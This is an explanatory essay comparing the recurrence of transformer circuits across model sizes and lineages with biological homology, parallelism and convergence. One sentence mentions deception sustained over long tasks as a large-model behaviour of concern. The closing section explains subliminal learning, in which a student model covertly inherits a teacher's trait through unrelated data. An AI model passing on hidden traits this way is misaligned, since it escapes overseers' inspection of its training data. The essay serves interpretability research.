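# When circuits found in small models should be expected to reappear in large ones

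## Features, circuits and the claim that they recur

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers choose a network's design and training data, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it, and nobody writes down the procedure those numbers carry out. Researchers try to recover that procedure, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. Most of their detailed results come from small networks. One of the best understood kinds has only two layers, while the largest language models can have a hundred or more. Whether the results apply to large models depends on universality, the claim that separately trained networks form the same internal parts.

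### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the work on language models concerns the transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. It turns each token into a vector (a list of several hundred to many thousand numbers), then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A layer usually has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

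Each part adds its output to the vector it received instead of replacing it. If $h$ is the vector on entering a layer, then leaving normalisation aside

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel, where a head in the tenth layer can read what a head in the second layer wrote. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score for each token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ask how much each component added to it.

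An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at that position and every earlier one. It attends to positions whose keys match the query well, and copies a transformed version of the residual stream at those positions to the current one. One set of weights determines where the head reads from, and a separate set determines what it copies.

A model's parameters, or weights, are its adjustable numbers. They start at random values, and training changes them little by little as the model predicts billions of training tokens. A seed is the random number that sets the starting values and often the order of the data, so any differences between two runs that vary only in their seed are due to chance. Researchers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and can use them to watch a circuit form. A model family, such as Pythia, is a set of models of different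 sizes that a developer trains with the same recipe.

### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations (the values its components produce on a given input). Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found many such neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1, including some for curves and some for dog heads. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They attributed such mixtures to superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over several neurons that also serve other features, allowing it to represent more features than it has neurons.

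The definition of a feature is still loose. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as units that cannot be split into simpler independent ones, whether or not a human could name them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ties each feature to a concept and requires that changing the feature alters the behaviour associated with that concept. Two people comparing the same pair of models, each using one of these definitions, could count different things as features.

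A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for the network's behaviour on a given task. Olah and colleagues used features as the nodes of a circuit. Much of the later work on language models uses whole attention heads and MLPs instead, which are coarser but easier to switch off. A component role is what a part of a circuit does, such as copying a name, regardless of which head does it.

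### How researchers find and check a circuit

The basic tool is ablation, in which a researcher removes or overwrites a component's output and measures how much worse the model performs. The crudest version sets the output to zero, but later components may rely on its usual level, so zeroing it can disrupt them too. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zeroing gave noisy results and instead substituted the component's average output over a set of comparable sentences. This removes the information that varies between those sentences and keeps what they share.

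In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a corrupted input, such as a sentence with the names changed, and stores the activations. The researcher then runs the model on the original sentence, but replaces one component's output with the stored one. If the model's preference for the right answer drops, that component carried information the answer depends on. Path patching narrows the swap to particular connections between components.

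A list of important components is still only a hypothesis. To test it, the researcher keeps the candidate circuit $C$ intact, overwrites everything else in the model $M$, and measures how much of the task score $F$ remains:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C)}{F(M)}.$$

A study might accept the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the full model's performance. Any such threshold is a convention, and the result depends heavily on the choice of $F$. A circuit can get the answer right and still fail to reproduce much of the rest of the model's prediction. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that circuits with about 3% of the largest model's connections kept 83–94% of its accuracy. But over the whole probability distribution for the next token, the largest model's circuits differed from the full model about twice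 as much as the smallest model's circuits did.

### The induction circuit

Elhage and colleagues began with the simplest transformers they could, with at most two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, hoping to find patterns that would also apply to larger ones. In two-layer models they found the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. If B followed A earlier in the text, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict B after a second A. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a text about Mr Dursley, whose name is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "Mr D" appears again, the circuit promotes "urs".

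Two heads in different layers do this together. The previous-token head writes into each position a record of the token just before it, so the position of "urs" records that "D" preceded it. At the new "D", the query of the induction head, which is in a later layer, matches keys at positions that follow a "D". The induction head therefore attends to "urs" and raises its logit. A one-layer model cannot do this, because the induction head needs the previous-token head's output to make the match. Elhage and colleagues showed that the circuit also works on repeated sequences of random tokens, so it does not depend on stored phrases.

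*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) followed 34 transformers of various sizes through training. Induction heads appeared abruptly, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Because the mechanism was much harder to read from the weights of large models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. Such a head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and makes that token more likely to be predicted next. They considered their evidence that these heads account for most of the improvement to be strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only correlational for large models. A head in a large model can pass this behavioural test without anyone having examined the components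 that feed into it.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues looked for a circuit in a model trained on natural text. They had GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads, complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". They scored the model by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. The difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences. This measure is lenient because it compares only two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the same model's accuracy on the task is 79.7%.

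The circuit works in three steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name. At the second "John" they attend to the first one and write its position into the residual stream.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it changes the queries of the heads in the next step so that they attend less to "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

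Wang and colleagues traced these steps backwards from the output by path patching. Three name-mover heads had the strongest positive effect on the score. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five most favoured tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers also found induction heads, but the circuit unexpectedly uses their output as a pointer to the first "John", not to predict the token after it. Finding an induction head in another model therefore doesn't establish what role it plays there.

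The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven classes and keeps 87% of the full model's score. That is above the 80% mark, but the account is known to be incomplete. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Faithfulness is a poor test for such backup heads, because a smaller circuit without them did about as well on it. A stricter test is to knock out the same parts of the circuit and of the full model and check whether the two still behave alike. They did for randomly chosen parts, but a deliberate search for bad cases found differences as large as 87% of the original score. The analysis also left the role of the MLPs largely open. Any comparison between this circuit and one in a second model therefore relies on a partial description.

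### The universality claim

In 2020, Olah and colleagues claimed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called all three claims speculative and noted that Theodor Schwann's 1839 statement of cell theory also made three claims, the last of which was badly wrong.

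"Zoom In" offers only what it calls anecdotal evidence for its last claim, universality. Curve detectors, and detectors for places where fine detail meets smooth background, appeared in image classifiers of different designs. Some of the same low-level features also appeared in models trained on a different set of images. The paper argues that showing that neurons in two models fire together would not be enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies will often fire together too. A proper test would first establish what the features are and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each model.

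Their essay is clearer about why the answer matters. If universality holds in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use its entries for every model. If it is mostly false, they would have to pick a handful of important models, study each one from scratch, and hope that developers do not replace them every year. In intermediate cases, some lessons would transfer and others would not. Six years later, the evidence points to an intermediate case. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues find support for recurring algorithms and weaker, more fragile support for recurring representations.

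The claim is vague until one says how the models differ. The least demanding version is recurrence across models that share a design and training data and differ only in their random seed. Even this can fail at the level of individual neurons. Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons were universal, according to Rai and colleagues.

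Recurrence across architectures is a stronger claim, because the models' components differ. DeepSeek-V3, for example, replaces the ordinary MLP with a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. Most of the early evidence from image classifiers concerns recurrence across architectures.

A larger model has more layers and heads than a small one, so no particular head in it ought to match the sixth head of layer nine in GPT-2 small. The larger model may divide one role among several heads, or have the capacity for a method that the small model could not fit. A circuit could form under every seed at 100 million parameters and be replaced by another at 10 billion, so agreement between seeds is weak evidence that a circuit will recur at other sizes. GPT-2 small also differs from a leading model of 2026 in architecture, data and training recipe, as well as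 size.

Size matters most in practice because small models take less computation to analyse. Running the strict test of the indirect-object circuit in full would mean testing every subset of its parts, which was more than Wang and colleagues could compute even for 26 heads. Yet the behaviours of most concern, such as deception kept up over a long task, may appear only in large models. Rai and colleagues advise researchers to study tasks that a model already performs well, since a model that performs badly may have no mechanism to find. A small model therefore has no circuit for a behaviour that only large models show, though it may still have parts, such as induction heads, that the larger circuit reuses. When small and large models share a behaviour, the whole circuit is a candidate to carry over, provided there is some reason to think that the large model produces the behaviour in the same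 way.

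## Homology, parallelism and convergence in biology

Biologists have long had to decide whether structures in two different organisms are the same part, and close resemblance has often misled them. They distinguish three ways two species can come to share a trait. In homology, both species inherited it from a common ancestor. In convergence, they acquired it independently, from different starting points. In parallelism, they acquired it independently, but from the same kind of starting point and by the same kind of process. Biologists still disagree about how to apply these definitions.

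### From Owen to Lankester

In 1843 the English anatomist Richard Owen defined a homologue as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". He defined an analogue as a part with the same function as a part in another animal. A mole's digging limb and a bat's wing have different functions, but Owen could recognise them as homologues from the position and connections of their bones. His definition did not depend on common descent. He thought of vertebrates as variations on an ideal plan, and most biologists replaced this plan with a common ancestor only after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859.

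Ray Lankester, a zoologist, argued in 1870 that the word "homology" was still too closely tied to Owen's idealism. He proposed "homogeny" for similarity due to common descent and "homoplasy" for similarity that arose separately. Biologists kept using "homology" instead of "homogeny", but they adopted "homoplasy", which now covers both convergence and parallelism. The hearts of birds and mammals are homologous as hearts, but the two groups separately evolved the complete wall that divides the heart into four chambers, so the wall is homoplastic.

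### Patterson's three tests

In 1982, the palaeontologist Colin Patterson set out three tests for whether a part of one species is homologous to a part of another.

The two parts in a proposed homology should first be similar in position, structure and development, though passing this similarity test only makes homology worth investigating. Under the conjunction test, the parts are not homologous if both ever occur in the same organism. Patterson's example was an angel, which would refute the idea that wings are modified arms because it has both. To pass the last test, congruence, the trait must group species in the same way as other homologies do. Hair, milk and the three small bones of the middle ear all place bats with the other mammals, so a trait that placed them with birds would fail.

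Patterson tabulated the results that each relation should give, including these four:

| Relation | Similarity | Conjunction | Congruence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homology | pass | pass | pass |
| Serial homology | pass | fail | pass |
| Parallelism | pass | pass | fail |
| Convergence | fail | pass | fail |

Serial homology is the correspondence between repeated parts of one body, such as two vertebrae, or an arm and a leg. Such parts fail the conjunction test because they occur together. Duplicated genes fail it for the same reason. The alpha and beta chains of human haemoglobin, for example, come from two genes that descend from a single ancestral gene, and people normally carry both.

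Congruence is the only test that separates homology from parallelism, and it is often the hardest to apply. It requires a family tree, which biologists infer from traits they have to assume are homologous. Using many independent traits, and now thousands of genes, reduces this circularity, but when the tree is uncertain, the result of the test is too.

The table separates parallelism from convergence by similarity alone. Parts count as convergent if their likeness breaks down on close inspection, but the table doesn't specify how close the inspection should be.

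### Where parallelism shades into convergence

Sticklebacks are a clear case of parallelism, because separate populations started from the same kind of ancestor and changed by the same route. After the last ice age, marine sticklebacks colonised many freshwater lakes, and in several lakes their descendants lost their pelvic spines. In many of these populations, the cause was a deletion in the same stretch of DNA. That stretch normally switches on a gene called *Pitx1* in the developing pelvis.

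Rock pocket mice are harder to classify. Dark-furred populations live on dark lava in the American Southwest. Mutations in the gene *Mc1r* account for the colour of one population in Arizona, but populations of the same species in New Mexico became dark through other genes. Variants of *Mc1r* also darken the plumage of snow geese. Classifying by kinship makes the two groups of mice a case of parallelism and the Arizona mice and the geese a case of convergence, but classifying by the gene responsible reverses the labels. Jeff Arendt and David Reznick used evidence of this kind in 2008 to argue that biologists should drop the distinction and call all such cases convergence.

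The difficulty remains if we look for "the same mechanism". *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism*, a review, notes that two different mutations in one gene can produce the same trait in entirely different ways. It also discusses a definition based on protein structure, under which two plants that make the same compound evolved in parallel if their enzymes share a structural lineage, and converged if the enzymes have no structural similarity. The review expresses doubt that a definition built for enzymes would work for the rest of evolution.

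Otto Haas, writing with George Gaylord Simpson in 1946, preferred a purely geometric definition that leaves out mechanisms. Under it, two lineages converge when they become more alike than their ancestors were, and evolve in parallel when they change in the same direction without becoming more alike. Grasshoppers and walruses that both grew larger over time would then be a case of parallelism, even if nothing in their development connected the two trends, but Simpson wanted parallelism to require that shared ancestry be part of the cause.

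Pearce (2012), in *Convergence and Parallelism in Evolution*, argues that two later attempts to draw a sharp distinction also fail. Pearce defends a version of Stephen Jay Gould's older idea of considering the developmental mechanism separately from the finished trait and accepting that there will be grey areas. This approach seems the most useful because biologists have to name the mechanism they mean, so two who disagree about a case can find out whether they had different mechanisms in mind.

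The developmental biologist Brian Hall took the argument further in 2007. Because all living things share ancestors if traced back far enough, he saw homology and homoplasy as the ends of a continuum. He placed parallelism between them, along with vestigial organs and the reappearance of lost ancestral traits, because all of these draw on inherited developmental machinery. Hall's view explains why so many cases are hard to classify, but the extremes still differ as much as before, as the standard examples of wings and eyes show.

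### Wings, eyes and deep homology

The wings of birds and bats contain the same bones, including a humerus, a radius, an ulna, and the bones of the wrist and digits. Their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago and had these bones in its front legs. The two wings pass all three tests as forelimbs but fail congruence as wings, because that ancestor did not fly, and birds and bats are each more closely related to many animals that never flew than to each other. They also fail similarity as wings, because a bat's wing is a membrane stretched over long fingers, while a bird's is a surface of feathers on an arm with a reduced and partly fused hand.

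The eyes of vertebrates and of cephalopods such as squid and octopuses are the standard example of convergence. Both work like a camera, with a single lens focusing an image on a retina. In vertebrates, the retina grows out of the brain and its light-sensitive cells lie behind the nerve fibres, which leave through a hole that causes the blind spot. In cephalopods, the eye develops from the skin, the fibres run behind the light-sensitive cells, and there is no blind spot. *Convergence and Reducibility as Transferability Filters in Biomimetic Design* distinguishes functional convergence, where lineages solve the same problem, from structural convergence, where they also arrive at a similar architecture. The two eyes converge structurally in their optics but much less in their wiring.

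Even so, the eyes are not entirely independent. Both detect light with proteins called opsins, which descend from opsins in a common ancestor, and in both groups the gene *Pax6* helps to control eye development. In 1995 researchers in Walter Gehring's laboratory switched on the mouse version of *Pax6* in parts of developing fruit flies where the gene is normally inactive, and extra eyes grew there. These were compound fly eyes rather than mouse eyes, because the mouse gene had started the fly's own programme for building an eye.

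Neil Shubin, Cliff Tabin and Sean Carroll call this kind of inheritance deep homology. In *Deep homology and the origins of evolutionary novelty* (2009), they reviewed animal eyes, the limbs of land vertebrates and the giant horns of beetles, and concluded that each arose through changes to genetic regulatory circuits already present in early animals. Such structures can be new, and can evolve many times, even though the processes that generate them are old and shared. A biologist who finds *Pax6* active in two eyes therefore learns something about how each begins to develop, but very little about whether their lenses or retinas correspond.

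### Inferring a process from a pattern

In *What does convergent evolution mean?* (2015), Tristan Stayton warns against concluding that natural selection drove distant lineages towards the best solution just because they arrived at similar forms. Some biologists define convergence as a pattern, similarity that evolved independently, while others include a cause in the definition, usually adaptation to similar conditions. Someone who switches between the definitions may find the pattern and assume the cause. *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for convergent evolution* lists several other possible causes, including biases in how genomes and development produce variation, shared limits on what bodies can be like, and chance.

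Chance can do more than one might expect. Suppose that 20 lineages each settle at random on one of 50 equally likely forms. There are 190 pairs of lineages, and each pair has a 1 in 50 chance of matching, so the expected number of matching pairs is

$$\binom{20}{2}\times\frac{1}{50} = 3.8.$$

A naturalist who reported only those matches would have a long list of convergences that needed no explanation. Stayton proposes measuring the convergence and comparing it with a null model, which gives the amount that would arise without the proposed cause. A list of examples cannot replace this comparison, because it omits the lineages that did not converge and the number of forms available.

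### Sea slugs that swim alike

Animal behaviour raises the same questions, with the complication that two nervous systems can produce the same movement in different ways. Nudibranchs, a group of sea slugs, are useful for studying this because they have large neurons that biologists can identify individually and match between species by shape, chemistry and connections. In *Homology and Homoplasy of Swimming Behaviors and Neural Circuits in the Nudipleura*, Newcomb, Sakurai and colleagues counted 60 nudibranch species with published reports of swimming, out of at least 2,000 to 3,000. Forty of the 60 swim by moving the body from side to side.

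The sea slugs *Melibe leonina* and *Dendronotus iris* both swim by bending left and right about once every three seconds. In each, a small network called a central pattern generator produces the rhythm. Neurons on the left and right inhibit each other, so the two sides fire alternately. Newcomb and colleagues report that in *Melibe*, two pairs of neurons, Si1 and Si2, take part. *Dendronotus* has both pairs too, but only its Si2 neurons alternate. A strong electrical connection joins its left and right Si1 neurons, which do not inhibit each other and fire irregularly during swimming.

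Sakurai and Katz (2017), in *Artificial Synaptic Rewiring Demonstrates that Distinct Neural Circuit Configurations Underlie Homologous Behaviors*, tested a third pair, Si3. They applied the drug curare, which selectively blocked the Si3 synapses in both species. In *Melibe* the bursts of activity became longer and the rhythm slowed, while in *Dendronotus* the rhythm stopped. They then replaced the blocked synapses with artificial ones, using a computer that read each neuron's voltage and injected the current that the synapse would have supplied. This restored the original rhythm in both species.

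With curare still present, they also used artificial synapses to connect the neurons of *Dendronotus* in the arrangement found in *Melibe*, and the neurons began to burst again. Wiring alone could therefore explain why the two species respond differently to the drug. *Command neuron for a half-center oscillator* (Sakurai, 2019) describes a later comparison, in which a single identified neuron turned out to be part of the rhythm generator in one nudibranch species and a command neuron for swimming in another.

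The homology of the swimming itself is less certain than the 2017 title suggests. Sakurai (2017), in *Melibe and Dendronotus Dynamic Clamp paper*, calls it likely because both species belong to a branch of the evolutionary tree in which every family has members that swim this way. Newcomb and colleagues had earlier considered four possible histories. In three, the two species inherited side-to-side swimming from a common ancestor. In the fourth, it evolved independently as many as seven times. The simplest history is possible only if one rare species, *Trapania velox*, was misclassified because of a vague description from 1901. All four leave out the roughly 97% of species with no record of swimming. If those were included, swimming might have arisen separately in each of the 16 families where it occurs. If the behaviour is homologous, it stayed the same while its circuit changed. If not,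 the two lineages independently evolved similar behaviour using some of the same inherited neurons, which is parallelism.

Newcomb and colleagues suspect parallelism in two other sea slugs, *Tritonia diomedea* and *Pleurobranchaea californica*, which swim by bending up and down. Their lineages separated about 125 million years ago, yet both rhythm generators include homologues of the same two types of neuron. Slugs that cannot swim also have one of these types, so it probably existed before swimming evolved. In *Melibe* neither type belongs to the rhythm generator, although one of them can start the rhythm or briefly halt it. Newcomb and colleagues conclude that behaviour is "a good first approximation" to the underlying mechanism but does not predict it. They base this conclusion on four species, two for each style of swimming.

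### One rhythm from many settings

In the sea slugs, different wiring produced similar behaviour. A circuit with a single wiring plan can also vary a great deal in the strength of its connections. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, studied this in the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern that nerve cells near a lobster's stomach generate. Three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order. Prinz and colleagues reduced the network to three model neurons and seven synapses. They gave four synapses five possible strengths each and the other three synapses six, and used five, five and six versions of the three neurons. Then they simulated every combination:

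$$5^4 \times 6^3 \times (5 \times 5 \times 6) = 20{,}250{,}000.$$

About 20% of these circuits, 4,047,375, fired in the right order. For a stricter standard, Prinz and colleagues measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, in recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%, all 15 features fell within the range of the real animals. The circuits that met this standard included all 150 combinations of neuron versions, and six of their seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum of 100 nanosiemens, a unit of electrical conductance. The seventh synapse, from the LP neuron to the PY neuron, is weak in real lobsters and exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits.

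Nearly 98% of the combinations failed the stricter test, so the settings are far from arbitrary. Whether a circuit works depends mostly on how its settings combine, so a strong synapse can be harmless in one circuit and ruinous in another. The simulations were also simplified, and Prinz and colleagues point out that real circuits must keep working under various chemical modulators, which could rule out some of the combinations that passed.

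Later models also show that the settings can vary widely. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of simulated pyloric circuits, all with the same firing order, in which seven of 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their permitted range. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* found that, in 100 circuits with different parameters but similar output, the rhythm withstood changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own electrical properties.

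### Homologous as what?

A claim of homology is incomplete unless it specifies the level at which the two things correspond. Bird and bat wings are homologous as forelimbs. Squid and human eyes are not homologous as camera eyes, but their opsins are homologous as proteins. Homologous structures can also depend on different genes. Fruit flies use a gene called *bicoid* to lay out the front end of the embryo, and most other insects lack this gene, yet a fly's head is homologous to a beetle's. *Toward a theory of homology* attributes such mismatches to the way developmental systems allow molecules and anatomy to evolve separately.

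The two swimming sea slugs, *Melibe* and *Dendronotus*, have homologous neurons and probably homologous swimming behaviour, but part of the wiring between the neurons differs. Someone who had studied only *Melibe* would have had good reason to expect the same neurons in *Dendronotus*, but would have wrongly predicted how curare affects its swimming.

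## What common descent could mean for two neural networks

A neural network can start from another network's weights. Developers often copy a trained model, then train the copy further or remove some of its layers to make it smaller. Each attention head in the new model then comes from a particular head in the old one. Two components are homologous in the strict sense if their weights both derive from the same component of an earlier network.

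By this standard, a small model and a large model trained separately have no homologous circuits. Each began with random weights, which contained no circuit to inherit. Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M could not have begun with the same weights, because they differ in number of layers and vector length. If both have an induction circuit, each formed it independently.

### From copies to strangers

The table lists the main ways in which two networks can be related, from closest to most distant.

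| Relation | What the two models share | Nearest biological relation |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one run | One set of weights at two stages of training | One animal at two ages |
| Fine-tuned versions of one base | All the base's weights, which further training then changed | Homology |
| A pruned or grown model and its source | Some of the weights, or duplicates of them | Homology, with lost or duplicated parts |
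| A distilled model and its teacher | The teacher's outputs, and sometimes some weights | Imitation, or homology if the developer copied weights |
| Runs from the same starting weights | Random numbers that contain no circuit | Parallelism from an identical start |
| Different sizes of one recipe | Design, data and training method | Parallelism |
| Different recipes | The task and perhaps the general design | Convergence |

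Fine-tuning is further training on new data. Pruning removes weights, heads or layers, while growing adds them, often by duplicating existing ones. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. How closely distillation relates the two models is debatable, since a student that learns only from outputs inherits no weights.

Growing is the only one of these relations in which a large model's circuit could literally descend from a small model's. Pruning and distillation usually go from a large model to a small one.

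### Fine-tuned copies keep the circuit

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested whether a circuit survives fine-tuning. They gave Llama-7B a list of objects in seven labelled boxes and asked what one box contained. Using path patching, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. Some heads determine the right object's position in the list, others pass that position on, and a last group retrieves the object at that position.

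They then kept the same 72 heads, without adjustment, in three fine-tuned versions of the model. Faithfulness was 0.97 in Vicuna-7B, which was fine-tuned on conversations, and 0.89 and 0.88 in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, which were fine-tuned on arithmetic. Random sets of 72 heads had almost no accuracy in any of the models.

Arithmetic training also raised accuracy on the boxes from 66% to 82%. When Prakash and colleagues searched from scratch for circuits in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, including roughly all of the original 72. The added heads had the same roles as the old ones. Copying the outputs of the object-fetching heads from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B was enough to match that model's accuracy. This works only if both models encode the information in nearly the same directions, which there is reason to expect of copies of one base but not of separately trained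 models.

This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can preserve a circuit, though it covers only one task and one base model. It is much weaker evidence that the circuit is common, because Llama-7B and its three descendants count as one case of the circuit arising, just as four species of bat count as one case of flight evolving.

A model may not need a structure it inherits. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compares some structures in trained networks to vestigial organs. Image classifiers often develop neurons that respond strongly to only one class of image, such as cats, yet the classifiers perform better if researchers stop these neurons from forming. Such a structure could persist in every descendant of a model without helping any of them.

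### Pruning can keep every head and reverse the result

In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) pruned GPT-2 small in 12 ways, without further training, and examined its indirect-object circuit each time. Before pruning, the model preferred the right name in 94.8% of their sentences.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed the half of the attention heads with the smallest query weights, which included the name movers and the other heads near the output. Accuracy fell to 45.7%, close to guessing between the two names. Removing 30% of the MLP neurons instead, again chosen by the size of their weights, left all 26 heads of the circuit in place, but accuracy fell to 17.7%. One of the main name movers now gave 65% of its attention to the wrong name and 5% to the right one. They conclude that the head could still copy names but depended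 on the missing neurons to find the right one.

The heads in the second model have the same weights as those in the original, so they are homologous under any definition, but the circuit as a whole has the opposite effect. Owen's definition of homology allowed for this change of function. Further training might have repaired the circuit, so these models show what can happen to an inherited circuit, not what usually happens in the pruned models that developers release.

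### Distilled students: descent or imitation?

DistilGPT2 has 82 million parameters and six layers. Its teacher was GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared how the two models continue a series of numbers scattered through a text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". They matched three heads by role. The table gives each head's layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero, and how far the task score fell when they ablated the head.

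| Component role | Head in GPT-2 small | Fall in score | Head in DistilGPT2 | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | 4.4 | 33% | 2.4 | 88% |
| Moves them to the last position | 7.11 | 42% | 3.11 | 73% |
| Attends to the last number to find the next | 9.1 | 35% | 4.1 | 78% |

The student relies much more on each head than the teacher does, probably because it has fewer backups. The teacher has a fourth head with no counterpart in the student, and one of the student's MLPs seems to perform the functions of two of the teacher's.

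The head numbers suggest how this resemblance came about. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two heads along with all their weights leaves the model's outputs unchanged. All three head numbers match the teacher's, which would happen by chance only once in $12^3 = 1{,}728$ cases if the student had formed these heads independently. *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models* (Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues, 2021) reports that DistilBERT, an earlier student model, started with copies of its teacher's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11. A model card on Azure AI describes DistilGPT2's training as similar to DistilBERT's. If its developers copied the same layers, the teacher's layers 4, 7 and 9 became the student's layers 2, 3 and 4, where the matching heads are. The student's matching heads are therefore probably literal descendants of the teacher's.

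The evidence from the indirect-object task does not fit direct copying of heads from the teacher, GPT-2 small, to the student, DistilGPT2. Copying would put the teacher's name mover head 9.9 at head 4.9 in the student, but the closest match is head 5.2. However, that match is loose, and DistilGPT2 cannot do the task, with an average score of −0.29 compared with 3.26 for GPT-2 small.

Haskins and Adams also devised an alignment score, with a maximum of 1, that combines how similar matched components are with how similar their importance is. On the number task, the score was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and a 4-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA made from it by pruning and then distillation. It was 0.95 for GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2, and 0.77 for GPT-2 small and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student. This is the order expected from common descent. However, the score compares activations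 coordinate by coordinate, which favours models with copied weights, and DistilBERT also has a different design, so the gap is hard to attribute to descent alone.

Training on a teacher's outputs alone seems to transmit much less of its mechanism. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to teach the box task to a 1-billion-parameter one. They paired student and teacher heads whose ablation had similar effects, then scored from 0 to 1 how far inputs with similar representations in one head also had similar representations in the other. Training on the teacher's answers raised the student's accuracy from 68% to 73–75%, depending on how many of its weights they trained, but raised the similarity of the heads only from 0.37 to 0.41. When they also rewarded similarity directly, it reached 0.71 and accuracy rose to 77%. The student's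 heads also became more like the teacher's in how much each mattered to the task, although the training had not directly rewarded this.

The student already had a circuit for this task, so it could improve without learning the teacher's. The two models were also related, because Meta had made its 1-billion-parameter model partly by pruning an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Matching attention heads by importance could easily have missed heads that shared an origin.

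### Do shared starting weights matter?

Two runs can start from the same random weights and then see different data. Most of the evidence on whether the shared start matters comes from subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives a typical example, in which researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and have it continue lists of numbers. They fine-tune a student, a copy of the same base model, on those lists. The student then starts to name owls when asked about animals, although the lists never mention them.

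Cloud and colleagues explained this by the shared starting point. In a simplified version of their argument, the base model has weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has weights $\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the direction of the change that produced the love of owls and $\varepsilon$ is its small size. The teacher's outputs on the number lists then differ from the base model's by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ gives the effect of each weight on each output. If the student starts at $\theta_0$ and takes a small step $\delta$ to reduce its squared error on those outputs, then

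$$\delta = \eta\,\varepsilon J^{\top}J\Delta, \qquad \delta^{\top}\Delta = \eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

where $\eta$ is a positive step size. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) considers what such a step does to the squared distance between student and teacher, which changes by

$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2 - 2\varepsilon\,\delta^{\top}\Delta.$$

This is negative if $\delta^{\top}\Delta$ is positive and the step is small enough, so imitating the teacher on numbers also moves the student towards the weights that favour owls. A student that starts elsewhere has a different $J$, and $\Delta$ has no special meaning for it.

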